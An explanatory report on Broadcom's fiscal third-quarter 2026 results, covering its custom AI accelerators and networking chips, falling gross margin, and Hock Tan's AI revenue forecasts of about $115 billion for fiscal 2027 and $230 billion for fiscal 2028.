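# Broadcom's fiscal third-quarter 2026 results and its AI chip forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028

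## Broadcom and the business of custom AI chips

Broadcom Inc. is a semiconductor and software company based in Palo Alto, California. It supplies custom AI chips to a few very large customers, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and makes the networking chips that connect thousands of processors in a data center. On September 2, 2026, Broadcom published its results for the fiscal quarter from May to July. On a conference call with analysts, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said he expected AI chip revenue of $58 billion for fiscal 2026. He forecast about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, which would double the business two years in a row. StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* is a transcript of the call in English and Chinese.

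### What the company sells

Much of Broadcom's history has little to do with AI. Its *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, traces the company's roots to AT&T's Bell Labs, Lucent and Hewlett-Packard and lists several businesses it has bought since. Broadcom now has two quite different segments. Semiconductors made up 70% of third-quarter revenue and infrastructure software made up 30% (Broadcom, 2026).

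The software is mostly VMware. Its main product, VMware Cloud Foundation, lets a company run its own data center much as a cloud provider does, with many applications sharing one pool of machines. Broadcom also sells mainframe software and the Symantec and Carbon Black security products. The AI forecasts exclude software, but software raises the company's overall profit margin because it costs far less to produce than chips.

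Broadcom divides its semiconductor business into AI and non-AI products. The non-AI products, which made up about a fifth of semiconductor revenue in the quarter, include Wi-Fi and radio parts for phones, controllers for disk drives, and chips for set-top boxes and broadband modems. The AI products are custom accelerators, which do the computing, and networking chips, which move data between them.

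AI data centers need networking chips because a large AI model does not fit on one accelerator. A data center spreads the work over thousands of them, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Broadcom's Tomahawk switches direct that traffic over Ethernet, the same open standard that links office computers, and its lasers and other optical parts carry the signals through fiber. Charlie Kawwas, who runs the semiconductor business, told analysts that even data center operators who use none of Broadcom's accelerators buy the Tomahawk 6. So some of what Broadcom counts as AI revenue comes from clusters that use other companies' processors.

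### Custom accelerators and GPUs

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of a neural network, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, by running many operations at once. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia, the main seller of GPUs, offers the same designs to many buyers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Nvidia holds about 70% of the AI chip market.

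Broadcom uses the term XPU for an accelerator that it develops with one customer for that customer's own workloads. Others in the industry tend to say ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), which is a broader term. Google calls its family of such chips tensor processing units (TPUs). Google and Broadcom have designed seven generations of TPUs together since 2014.

A custom chip can leave out circuits that its one customer would never use, and its designers can match computing power, memory and networking to the models it will run. But a new design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone knows whether the chip works, and that cost can't be spread across several buyers. The expense makes sense almost only for companies that need hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which largely explains why Broadcom has just six XPU customers.

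How the customer plans to use the chip also matters. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, as happens each time ChatGPT replies. This work is repeated on an enormous scale, so small savings per request add up. Most of Broadcom's current XPUs are for inference. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta, for example, runs inference on its custom chips but still buys very large numbers of Nvidia GPUs to train its most advanced models.

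Tan takes a harder line. Companies that want to lead in AI "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU," he said in June, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Tan has a commercial interest in this view, since Broadcom sells the custom chips these companies would use instead. Meta's practice suggests that a company can want both custom chips and third-party GPUs.

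### From workload to finished chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design software, divides chip development, from initial idea to volume production, into thirteen steps. Several overlap, so it is easier to follow one chip through the process. The example here is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom accelerator.

The design of a custom chip starts with the customer. OpenAI designed its chip's architecture around what it knew about the models it wanted to run, how it served them to users and where existing hardware lost time moving data. OpenAI (2026) credits Broadcom with the networking and the "silicon implementation", which means turning that architecture into something a factory can make.

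Engineers then describe the behavior of every part of the chip in a special programming language and test the description. On some projects, testing takes up to 70% of the total effort. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the description is new in most modern designs. The rest consists of ready-made blocks that the designers license or reuse from earlier chips. Part of Broadcom's strength is that it owns excellent ready-made circuits for moving data on and off a chip at high speed, which a customer can use if Broadcom also handles the rest of the chip design.

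Physical design comes next. Software converts the description into logic gates, and the engineers decide where to place each block on the silicon and how to route the wires between them. Once the layout passes its final checks, the team sends it to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Mistakes become very expensive after this handover, called the "tape-out". The foundry prints the circuit through a set of masks, which work like stencils, and one advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars. An error can mean new masks and months of delay. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Tan told analysts that Broadcom has consistently taken Google's TPUs from definition to production without a second attempt. This is Broadcom's own account, but if it is accurate, customers in a hurry have a good reason to stay with the company.

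TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also makes Amazon's and Microsoft's custom accelerators, makes Broadcom's AI chips. It makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many chips, spend three to four months in the factory.

To make an accelerator, the manufacturer packages a computing chip next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertically stacked memory chips. Placing the memory this close keeps a fast processor from spending much of its time waiting for data. The substrate, a layered board underneath, connects the silicon to the rest of the system. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from photographs that Jalapeño's computing chip measures about 840 square millimeters, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose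 at once. Six HBM modules surround it, and another chip probably handles input and output. Broadcom sells the memory as part of the package, and memory's growing share of the package is one reason the company's gross margin is falling.

After testing, the packages go onto boards and the boards into racks. For Jalapeño, a third company, Celestica, handles the boards and racks; in some other cases Broadcom supplies whole racks. Broadcom does little of the physical manufacturing. Its own factories are mainly for specialties such as lasers and radio filters, and in the third quarter it spent $0.5 billion on plant and equipment, against revenue of $29.6 billion.

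OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, and OpenAI says its own models sped up parts of the work. Tom's Hardware noted that one and a half to two years is more usual. Manufacturing and testing add more months, so most chips that ship in quantity in fiscal 2028 will already be in development. Broadcom can therefore know a good deal about which chips it will be selling two years from now, but the development schedule doesn't show how many it will sell.

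The split of work between customer and supplier also changes. Creative Strategies' *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* describes how hyperscalers, the companies that run their own very large data centers, outsource whatever is scarce, risky or urgent and try to take back the layers where doing so would save money or give them more control. They can also bring in a second supplier. Google has split the eighth generation of its TPU into an inference chip, the v8i, which Broadcom is shipping, and a training chip, the v8t, which went to the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. Broadcom warns investors that some of its customers may become competitors.

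### The six customers

On the call, Tan mentioned six XPU customers and discussed four. Google has worked with Broadcom the longest, for about ten years. Meta, with its MTIA family, and OpenAI, with Jalapeño, turned to custom accelerators within the last two or three years. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fits the definition of an XPU customer less neatly because Broadcom supplies it with Google's TPUs rather than chips Anthropic designed.

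Tan did not name the other two customers on the call. They may well be ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the Japanese company Fujitsu, which Tom's Hardware listed as Broadcom customers in its May overview, along with Google, OpenAI and Meta. Tan said that four of the customers are "simply going to be huge", which suggests that the missing names matter little for the forecasts.

Broadcom has few customers for its custom chips, so each one matters to its revenue. In fiscal 2025, the five largest end customers for all of its products, including software, accounted for about 40% of revenue. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, XPUs alone accounted for a similar share. They made up 73% of AI revenue, which works out to 41% of total revenue.

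### Fiscal years, profit and gigawatts

Broadcom's financial year ends on the Sunday closest to October 31 and takes the number of the calendar year in which it ends. Applied to the coming years, the rule gives these dates:

| Period | First day | Last day | Calendar months, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of fiscal 2026 | May 4, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | May to July 2026 |
| Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 | August 3, 2026 | November 1, 2026 | August to October 2026 |
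| Fiscal 2026 | November 3, 2025 | November 1, 2026 | Two months of 2025, ten of 2026 |
| Fiscal 2027 | November 2, 2026 | October 31, 2027 | Two months of 2026, ten of 2027 |
| Fiscal 2028 | November 1, 2027 | October 29, 2028 | Two months of 2027, ten of 2028 |

Fiscal 2027, the year of the $115 billion forecast, began about a month ago, but Broadcom has not yet reported its full-year results for fiscal 2026. It will do so on December 9. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026) still listed that date at the start of the month.

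Broadcom's fiscal year ends about two months before the calendar year, so a chip it ships in November 2027 counts toward fiscal 2028, even if the customer considers it part of its 2027 build-out. Because the business is doubling every year, this offset matters when comparing Broadcom's forecast with a customer's calendar-year plans. Assuming steady growth at that pace, any twelve-month period brings in about 12% more revenue than one that starts two months earlier, so $115 billion in fiscal 2027 would correspond to roughly $129 billion in calendar 2027.

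Broadcom reports profit both under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard American rules, and by its own non-GAAP measure, which leaves out certain costs. Revenue is the same under both. Third-quarter operating income was $16.0 billion under GAAP and $20.1 billion by the non-GAAP measure. About half of the $4.1 billion difference is share-based pay, and nearly all the rest is amortization, the gradual write-off of patents and other intangible assets that came with past acquisitions. There is a fair case for excluding amortization, since it uses no cash when it is booked. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, because paying employees in shares reduces the other shareholders' stakes in the company. Broadcom's executives mostly use the non-GAAP figures on calls with analysts.

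Guidance is a company's published estimate of its future results. For the fourth quarter, Broadcom expects total revenue of $34.8 billion. It describes its guidance as "only an estimate" and warns that actual results will differ, perhaps materially.

AI capacity is often measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts of electric power, about what a large nuclear reactor delivers. The industry uses this measure because the electricity supply limits what a data center can run, and because chip counts mean little when each generation differs so much from the last. Meta's MTIA 400 draws 1,200 watts and the MTIA 500, a later chip in the same family, draws 1,700, according to Tom's Hardware. At those figures, a gigawatt could run about 830,000 of the older chip or 590,000 of the newer one. The real numbers would be lower, since cooling, networking and the rest of the servers need power too.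 Although there would be fewer of the newer chips, Meta's specifications imply that they would do about 18% more arithmetic per second in total.

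## AI revenue and profit margins in the quarter

AI chips accounted for $16.7 billion of Broadcom's $29.6 billion in revenue between May and July 2026. The company calls this AI semiconductor revenue, which consists of sales of XPUs and of networking chips for AI data centers. Tan's forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 are for the same category of revenue.

### What counts as AI revenue

Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the three months to May 3, gives revenue, costs and operating income only for the company's two segments, semiconductors and software, with no separate line for AI. AI revenue is management's own subdivision of the semiconductor segment. Executives announce it in press releases and on calls without a matching cost figure, so outsiders have to estimate how profitable the AI chips are. The categories can also be loose. For example, when management explains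 the segment's growth in the 10-Q, it includes custom accelerators under "networking solutions".

AI semiconductor revenue excludes Broadcom's chips for phones, broadband and storage. It also excludes everything in the software segment, including VMware Private AI Cloud, which companies use to run AI on their own machines. The figure includes switches for clusters of other companies' GPUs and the high-bandwidth memory in an accelerator's package, even though other companies make that memory.

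Broadcom records most product sales when it hands over the goods in Penang, Malaysia, whether or not the buyer has a data center ready for them. AI revenue therefore reflects chips delivered, which may be well above the number in use.

### The quarter in figures

The table gives the main results in millions of dollars. The AI and other-chip figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly to the segment totals.

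| $ million | Q3 fiscal 2026 | Q2 fiscal 2026 | Q3 fiscal 2025 | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 29,591 | 22,187 | 15,952 | +86% |
| Semiconductors | 20,839 | 15,009 | 9,166 | +127% |
| AI chips | about 16,700 | about 10,800 | about 5,200 | +221% |
| Other chips | about 4,200 | about 4,200 | about 4,000 | +5% |
| Infrastructure software | 8,752 | 7,178 | 6,786 | +29% |
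| Gross profit, non-GAAP | 22,191 | 17,109 | 12,499 | +78% |
| Operating expenses, non-GAAP | 2,096 | 2,181 | 2,044 | +3% |
| Operating income, non-GAAP | 20,095 | 14,928 | 10,455 | +92% |
| Operating income, GAAP | 15,955 | 10,788 | 5,887 | +171% |
| Net income, non-GAAP | 16,372 | 12,074 | 8,404 | +95% |
| Net income, GAAP | 13,088 | 9,310 | 4,140 | +216% |
| Free cash flow | 13,665 | 10,262 | 7,024 | +95% |

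AI revenue was $16.7 billion, up 221% from a year earlier, which implies a year-ago figure of $5.2 billion. INDmoney's *Broadcom Q3 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) gives the same number. The increase of $11.5 billion was about 84% of the company's total revenue growth of $13.6 billion. Software contributed 14% of the growth, and all other chips together contributed between 1% and 2%. Excluding AI, Broadcom's revenue rose by about 20%. AI revenue grew by 54% from the second quarter to the third.

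Broadcom also relied on AI chips to meet its revenue forecast for the quarter. In June, Broadcom (2026) forecast revenue of about $29.4 billion. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* gives Tan's breakdown: $16.0 billion from AI chips, $4.5 billion from other chips and $8.9 billion from software. Revenue from other chips was about $0.3 billion below forecast, and software revenue was about $0.15 billion below. AI chip revenue was $0.7 billion above forecast, which more than made up for both shortfalls.

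Profit grew much faster under GAAP than by Broadcom's non-GAAP measure because the costs excluded from the non-GAAP figures fell from $4.6 billion to $4.1 billion even as sales grew. These costs equaled 21% of non-GAAP operating income, down from 44% a year earlier. Broadcom earned $2.68 per share under GAAP and $3.32 by the non-GAAP measure.

Broadcom's free cash flow, the cash it generated after paying for plant and equipment, was $13.7 billion, or 46% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. Fast growth tied up some cash, as customers' unpaid bills rose from $10.8 billion to $13.7 billion during the quarter.

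### XPUs and networking

XPUs brought in about $12.2 billion, or 73% of AI revenue, and networking brought in the remaining $4.5 billion or so. In StatementDog's transcript of the September call, Tan says that XPU shipments were "up over 3.5 times" from a year earlier and that AI networking revenue was up over 2.5 times. "Up 3.5 times" could mean 3.5 or 4.5 times as much, but the year-ago total of $5.2 billion fits only the first reading. Dividing $12.2 billion by 3.5 and $4.5 billion by 2.5 gives about $5.3 billion, while the other reading gives only $4 billion.

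On the June call, Tan said networking made up almost 40% of second-quarter AI revenue, which works out to a little under $4.3 billion. Networking revenue barely grew over the next three months, while XPU revenue rose from roughly $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion. Nearly all of the quarter's extra AI revenue came from accelerators, chiefly Google's Ironwood TPU, which Broadcom shipped in high volume to Google and Anthropic.

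Broadcom warns in its 10-Q that AI sales can fluctuate with the timing of customers' deployments, so one quarter's results don't establish a trend. Tan expects networking to grow as fast as XPUs over the next few years. Whether networking keeps pace will affect profit, because networking chips earn higher margins than XPUs.

The best-known of these chips is the Tomahawk 6. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* describes it as a high-bandwidth Ethernet switch chip designed mainly for AI and high-performance data centers. It handles 100 terabits per second, and Broadcom sells it in two versions, one with roughly 1,000 parallel lanes of 100 gigabits per second and the other with roughly 500 lanes of 200 gigabits per second.

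Customers first used the Tomahawk 6 for scale-out, which means linking racks of accelerators to one another. Scale-up, which means linking the accelerators inside a rack so closely that they can work almost as one machine, is harder for Ethernet. When an ordinary Ethernet network gets congested, switches may drop packets of data, which the sender then has to resend. Nobody notices the delay in an office, but in a calculation shared by dozens of accelerators, a late packet can leave expensive chips idle.

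Broadcom designed the Tomahawk Ultra for scale-up. Its selling point is low latency, a short delay between sending and receiving data. Tan told analysts that it matches existing alternatives on latency and packet loss. Kawwas, the semiconductor chief, said that customers were starting to deploy it in the August-to-October quarter, and that some were using it in GPU clusters as well as XPU clusters. He said it appeals to customers because Ethernet is an open standard, so equipment from any maker can connect to it.

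The Tomahawk 7 doubles the speed to 200 terabits per second. The company had only just sent the design to the foundry by the September call, so the chip added nothing to third-quarter revenue. Broadcom also sells PCI Express switches, which connect components at shorter range, and Jericho chips, which join AI clusters in separate data centers. Its optical parts include signal processors that clean up data sent over fiber.

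### Why gross margin is falling

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. Operating margin is the share left after research, sales and administration as well. Broadcom quotes both on a non-GAAP basis, and on that basis the two have moved in opposite directions over the past year:

| Share of revenue | Q3 fiscal 2025 | Q2 fiscal 2026 | Q3 fiscal 2026 | Q4 guidance |
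|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 78.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 73% |
| Operating expenses | 12.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% | about 7% |
| Operating margin | 65.5% | 67.3% | 67.9% | 66% |

Under GAAP, gross margin rose over the year from 67% to 69%. GAAP counts the amortization of acquired technology as a cost of the products. That cost was about $1.5 billion in both periods, so it was a much smaller share of the larger revenue.

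On a non-GAAP basis, the semiconductor segment had a gross margin of 67%, compared with 94% for software. Amie Thuener, who became chief financial officer in June, first told analysts in September that the semiconductor margin was about 76%, but corrected it to 67% later in the call. The other figures support the correction. Software contributed about $8.2 billion of the $22.2 billion total gross profit, which leaves $14.0 billion for semiconductors, or 67% of the segment's revenue of almost $21 billion. A 76% margin on chips would have put the whole company's gross margin at 81% instead of 75%. It would also be inconsistent with the segment's reported operating margin of 61%, because chip operating expenses were only 6% of the segment's revenue.

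Management usually attributes the decline to the mix of chips and software. Kirsten Spears, Thuener's predecessor, did so in June when she guided to a third-quarter gross margin of 74%, saying the fall did not represent "a structural change in semiconductor margin". The year-on-year comparison supports her claim. Thuener's figures for the chip segment's operating margin and expenses imply that its gross margin was also about 67% in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, but software, which has a margin above 90%, has since shrunk from 43% of revenue to 30%.

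Changes in the segments' shares of revenue explain much less of the decline between the second and third quarters of fiscal 2026, though. The company's gross margin fell from 77.1% to 75.0%. If only those shares had changed, it would have fallen to about 76.5%. More than two-thirds of the drop therefore came from changes in the segments' own margins. Chip gross margin fell from 69.5% in the second quarter, and a slightly higher software margin partly offset that decline.

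Deutsche Bank analyst Ross Seymore had suspected as much in June, when he pointed out that gross margin seemed to be falling more than the mix of chips and software could explain and asked about XPUs. Spears acknowledged that TPUs and other custom chips have lower margins, as does some of the wireless business, and that more TPUs would mean "pressure overall on margins". She described AI networking margins as very rich and expected them to offset some of the pressure, but networking hardly grew in the third quarter, so they could not offset much.

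Broadcom's additional AI chip sales in the third quarter had an estimated gross margin of roughly 60%. From the second quarter to the third, semiconductor revenue rose by $5.8 billion and the segment's gross profit by about $3.5 billion. Sales of other chips were flat and networking grew very little, so the estimate mostly reflects XPUs. Rounding in the reported software margin could shift it by about a percentage point. The estimate also assumes that margins stayed the same on the chips Broadcom was already selling in the spring, which may not be true if memory became more expensive for all of its chips.

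Rising XPU sales do not necessarily lower chip margins steadily. XPUs have grown from a little under 40% of the segment's sales a year ago to almost 60% now, yet its gross margin is about the same. One likely reason is that the lower-margin wireless business has become a much smaller part of the total.

### What memory does to the margin

Thuener also attributed the decline to memory. Each new accelerator tends to have more of it. For example, the TPU v8i, which began production shipments during the quarter, has more memory and bandwidth than Ironwood.

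As a hypothetical example, suppose an accelerator without memory sells for $10,000 and costs $3,000 to make, which gives a gross profit of $7,000 and a margin of 70%. If Broadcom then buys $3,000 worth of memory for the package and charges the customer exactly that, the gross profit is still $7,000, but the margin falls to 54% because the price is now $13,000.

If memory prices rise and Broadcom absorbs part of the increase to keep its customer, its profit per chip falls along with its margin. An outsider can't tell from the gross margin alone whether this is happening. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked on the September call how the rising cost of memory would affect margins in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Thuener confirmed that both XPUs and memory reduce gross margin but gave no figures, saying that the company gives guidance one quarter at a time.

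Selling whole racks would also lower gross margin, since racks contain even more equipment that Broadcom buys from others. If rack sales grow, the margin could fall further for reasons that have little to do with the chips. Tan and Spears insisted in June that the company sells "only chips". But the 10-Q for that quarter lists racks among Broadcom's products "in some cases", and in September Tan spoke of customers who ask for computing capacity in the form of racks.

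### Why operating margin has held up

Broadcom's operating expenses rose only from $2.04 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 to $2.10 billion a year later, while revenue nearly doubled. Operating expenses fell by 5.7 percentage points as a share of revenue and gross margin fell by 3.4 points, so operating margin rose from 65.5% to 67.9%, which executives call operating leverage. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* also reports this rise in operating margin.

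Total expenses were flat. Spending in the semiconductor segment rose 22% to $1.2 billion as Broadcom put more into research, but software spending fell from roughly $1.1 billion to a little over $900 million, offsetting the increase.

Broadcom's revenue rose by $7.4 billion from the second quarter, and its operating income rose by $5.2 billion. The company therefore kept about 70 cents of each additional dollar of revenue, above its average of 68 cents. Taken by itself, this suggests that the AI boom is making Broadcom more profitable per dollar of sales.

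Most of the improvement, however, came from software, which supplied 21% of the added revenue but about a third of the added operating income. Software's operating income grew by more than its revenue did because the segment also cut expenses. Broadcom kept about 59 cents of each added dollar of chip sales as operating income, less than the 62 cents it averaged on chips in the spring.

Accounting may also explain part of the jump in software revenue. When a customer signs a software contract that it can't cancel at will, Broadcom books the license part of the price immediately. These upfront licenses brought in $2.0 billion in the second quarter, more than 25% of software revenue. If more customers sign such contracts, revenue rises at once, even though they may be paying for several years of use.

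Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of ongoing contracts, is a steadier measure than reported software revenue. Its growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, while growth in reported software revenue rose from 9% to 29%. Tan attributed the faster reported growth to demand for a new version of VMware Cloud Foundation, which may well explain part of it. If software revenue had grown by only 15% and costs had not changed, the company's operating margin would have been about 67%, one percentage point lower than reported.

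### Tan's case against watching gross margin

In September, Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin instead. He argued that Broadcom can sustain its operating margin even as the product mix dilutes its gross margin, because revenue is growing far faster than the spending needed to support it.

Shareholders gain more from higher total profit than from a higher margin percentage. Broadcom's gross profit rose by $9.7 billion over the year, while its operating expenses rose by only about $50 million. The company doesn't need a new sales force or research department each time Google or Anthropic doubles an order for an existing chip. If it turned down XPU orders to protect a 78% gross margin, it would have a better ratio but make much less money.

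StockStory's *AVGO Q1 Deep Dive* noted the growing share of lower-margin AI chips in explaining why the shares fell after the June results. Broadcom sells XPUs to six customers, some of which can hire a second chip designer or do more of the work themselves. If a large customer bargained down the price of its next accelerator, the effect would tend to show up first in gross margin, while rapid growth could hide it in operating margin for some time. Broadcom's 10-Q lists its ability to maintain or improve gross margin among the risks to its business.

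Operating leverage also has little room left to raise margins, because operating expenses have already fallen to 7% of revenue from 13% a year ago. Fourth-quarter guidance has gross margin and operating margin both falling by about two points, with no visible help from expenses. Thuener correctly called the guided 66% operating margin "flat from a year ago", but it would be a decline from the third quarter. Broadcom may beat this guidance, as it did in the third quarter, when it had guided to a gross margin of 74% and an operating margin of 67%.

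Tan's claim is difficult to support over a longer period. To hold its operating margin at 68%, Broadcom has to keep 68 cents of each dollar of added revenue as operating profit, but the chip sales it added in the third quarter left about 60 cents before operating expenses. If AI revenue reached $230 billion a year with a 60% gross margin on the increase, and everything else continued at its third-quarter rate, total revenue would be about $282 billion and gross margin would fall to about 66%. Operating margin would be lower still, at about 60% if operating expenses doubled.

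Even so, annual operating income in this example would be about $170 billion, roughly twice the current rate. This supports Tan's view that growth matters more than the gross margin percentage, but not his expectation that operating margin will hold. To maintain that margin, Broadcom would need better margins on the XPUs it adds, or much faster networking growth than in the third quarter.

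## What the $115 billion and $230 billion forecasts say

Hock Tan told analysts on September 2 that Broadcom had "secured the supply to again double AI revenue to approximately $115 billion" in fiscal 2027. For fiscal 2028, he said it had "line of sight" to double AI revenue again, to $230 billion, and had secured the supply for that too. Both statements are about how many chips Broadcom can get made, but the 2028 one is also about sales that management can trace to its customers' plans. Tan did not say that customers had ordered $115 billion or $230 billion worth of chips.

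### Orders, bookings and looser kinds of forecast

Anthropic placed a $10 billion order with Broadcom in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 and, in the fourth, an $11 billion order for delivery in late 2026, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the December 2025 call. Bookings are the total value of the orders a company receives over a period, and its backlog is the orders it has not yet filled.

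Quarterly guidance is an estimate, but Broadcom can see most of what it will ship in the next quarter. Chips take months to make, so many of them are already in production when the company publishes its guidance. A multi-year outlook is an estimate for a much longer period, and customers may not have placed some of the orders behind it yet.

"Line of sight" is looser still. In June, Tan said he expected to deploy 3 gigawatts of Meta's custom chips through the end of 2028, but Meta had ordered only the first gigawatt, and the other two were part of a partnership agreement. In September he described all 3 gigawatts as "line of sight". OpenAI had committed by contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, while the more than 5 gigawatts Tan expects from it in 2028 are also "line of sight".

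Broadcom's four current AI revenue figures fall into these categories:

| AI revenue | Period | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| $21.7 billion | Fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 | Quarterly guidance |
| $58 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Three quarters of results plus the fourth-quarter guidance |
| About $115 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Multi-year outlook, with supply secured |
| $230 billion | Fiscal 2028 | Multi-year outlook based on "line of sight", with supply secured |

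None of the four is an order or a booking. The executives also used the terms loosely on the call. Tan called the long forecasts both an "outlook" and "guidance".

Broadcom's press release from the same day does not include the forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Its formal outlook gives only total revenue and operating margin for the fourth quarter, and even the $21.7 billion appears only in a quotation from Tan. The exact wording of the 2027 and 2028 forecasts has to come from a recording or transcript, and transcripts contain errors. In StatementDog's transcript, Tan expresses a high degree of confidence that "we won't ship $350 billion" of AI chips over the two years. He almost certainly said "will", since he was defending two forecasts that add up to $345 billion.

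Thuener, the chief financial officer, said the company does not intend to update the longer-term forecasts every quarter, so investors could learn little from an unchanged figure in December. The policy may not be strict, though. In June, Tan similarly said he was not trying to guide analysts on the 2027 forecast every quarter, but he gave a new figure three months later.

### How much of the revenue customers have ordered

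In December 2025, Tan said Broadcom had more than $73 billion in AI orders on hand and expected to deliver them over the next 18 months. Vivek Arya of Bank of America took this to mean roughly $50 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2026. Tan told him not to treat the $73 billion as a revenue forecast, because more orders would arrive during the 18 months.

He was right, because by September he expected $58 billion in AI revenue in fiscal 2026 alone. If AI revenue then grows just fast enough to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027, Broadcom will take in about $109 billion over the six quarters to spring 2027. The orders on hand in December 2025 would have covered only two-thirds of that.

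Bookings have since grown much larger. On the June call, Tan reported second-quarter AI bookings of over $30 billion, nearly three times the $10.8 billion that Broadcom shipped, according to MarketBeat's transcript. He said customers now order early because they have to line up memory, power and buildings as well as chips. Much of the $30 billion was not for immediate delivery, and he described some of it as "hope to have".

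Early orders let Broadcom see further ahead. Tan said its visibility had moved from 2027 to 2028 in three months. But early orders also make the December comparison a less useful guide. If customers are ordering sooner, a larger share of future revenue is already in the backlog, and fewer new orders will be added to it. Buyers who fear a shortage may also order more than they end up needing. Tan did not say on what terms customers could postpone or cancel orders.

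A rough minimum for Broadcom's backlog at the start of August is $67 billion, assuming no cancellations. This is December's $73 billion plus the $30 billion booked in the second quarter, minus the about $36 billion shipped in the first three quarters. It leaves out new orders from most of the first quarter and all of the third. Broadcom needs about $137 billion of AI revenue to meet its forecasts for the fourth quarter and fiscal 2027 combined, so the disclosed orders cover about half.

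The real backlog is surely higher, but Broadcom has not said by how much. In June, Harlan Sur of JPMorgan asked whether orders for delivery through the end of fiscal 2027 totaled at least $200 billion. Tan replied with his revenue forecast and gave no figure for the backlog. On the September call, he presented much larger forecasts but gave no figure for AI bookings.

### How the forecasts changed

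The table gives AI revenue in billions of dollars, as Broadcom forecast it on each quarterly call.

| Call | Next quarter, guided | Next quarter, reported | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8.2 | about 8 | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | under 10.8 | 10.8 | – | over 100 | – |
| June 2026 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 56 | over 100 | – |
| September 2026 | 21.7 | due December 9 | 58 | about 115 | 230 |

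The first-quarter result is approximate because it comes from Tan's rounded total of $19 billion for the first half of the year. Tan said only that second-quarter revenue was above the company's outlook.

Broadcom's September forecast of $115 billion for 2027 is about 3% higher than its June guidance implied, mostly because 2026 turned out better than expected. In June, Tan said AI revenue in 2027 would be "in the range of 2x" that of 2026, which he then expected to be $56 billion. Doubling that gives $112 billion. The increase looks as large as 15% when measured against the earlier forecast of "over $100 billion", but that figure was a minimum.

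The 2028 forecast was the main news. In June, Tan had said only that he expected substantial growth in 2028 and that Broadcom was still working on its supply for that year. By September, he considered that supply secured.

Third-quarter AI revenue beat guidance by about 4%. Tan's June forecast that AI revenue would double from the first half of fiscal 2026 to the second also looks accurate. The third-quarter result and fourth-quarter guidance total $38.4 billion, almost exactly twice the first half's $19 billion.

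This record is good but short, and it provides little evidence of whether Tan can forecast two years ahead. The guidance that Broadcom has met or beaten covered one quarter at a time, mostly chips already in production. No annual AI forecast can be checked against a full-year result yet. The first will be the one for fiscal 2026, which Tan gave in June, when the first half was already complete. Broadcom plans to report that result after the market closes on Wednesday, December 9, 2026, and to hold its call at 2 p.m. Pacific time. Fiscal 2027 will be the first full year with a result to compare against a forecast Tan made before the year began, and that result is about a year away.

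Broadcom's small beats may also come from a habit of setting its quarterly guidance slightly low. Tan told analysts that "we try to be conservative" because they always raise whatever number he gives them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that some analysts on the call also found the forecast conservative. A company with this habit will usually beat its guidance, whether or not it can foresee what its customers will buy in 2028.

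### The assumptions behind the forecasts

On the call, Tan in effect made an argument with four premises: customers want more chips than the forecasts include, Broadcom has secured the supply, the data centers will be ready, and the customers can pay. All four have to hold, because a shortfall in any one would cap AI revenue. For example, a customer's demand for more chips doesn't raise revenue if the customer has no data center to put them in.

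Tan is most confident about demand. He said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" than $115 billion in chips in 2027, and that customers' plans for the two years come to 30 gigawatts, more than he expects them to deploy in that time. His evidence is the customers' plans, which can change. On November 20, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said Google had cut 2027 shipments of the TPU 8i family by about one million units, mainly of the more expensive 8i Max. Eastmoney's *郭明錤：谷歌已削减了2027年博通设计的TPU 8i系列出货量约100万台* (2026) puts the cut at about 20% of the family's shipments that year. If demand exceeds supply, Anthropic or another customer may make up for the cut. The sections on the TPU v8i and on OpenAI's Jalapeño cover demand by customer.

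The second premise, supply, depends on advanced wafers, substrates and high-bandwidth memory. The third depends on land, power and buildings. "Chip supply and data center sites" covers both. Broadcom could in principle book revenue for chips that then sit in a warehouse, but Tan said he takes site readiness into account. That makes the forecasts more cautious, provided Broadcom and its customers judge construction schedules correctly.

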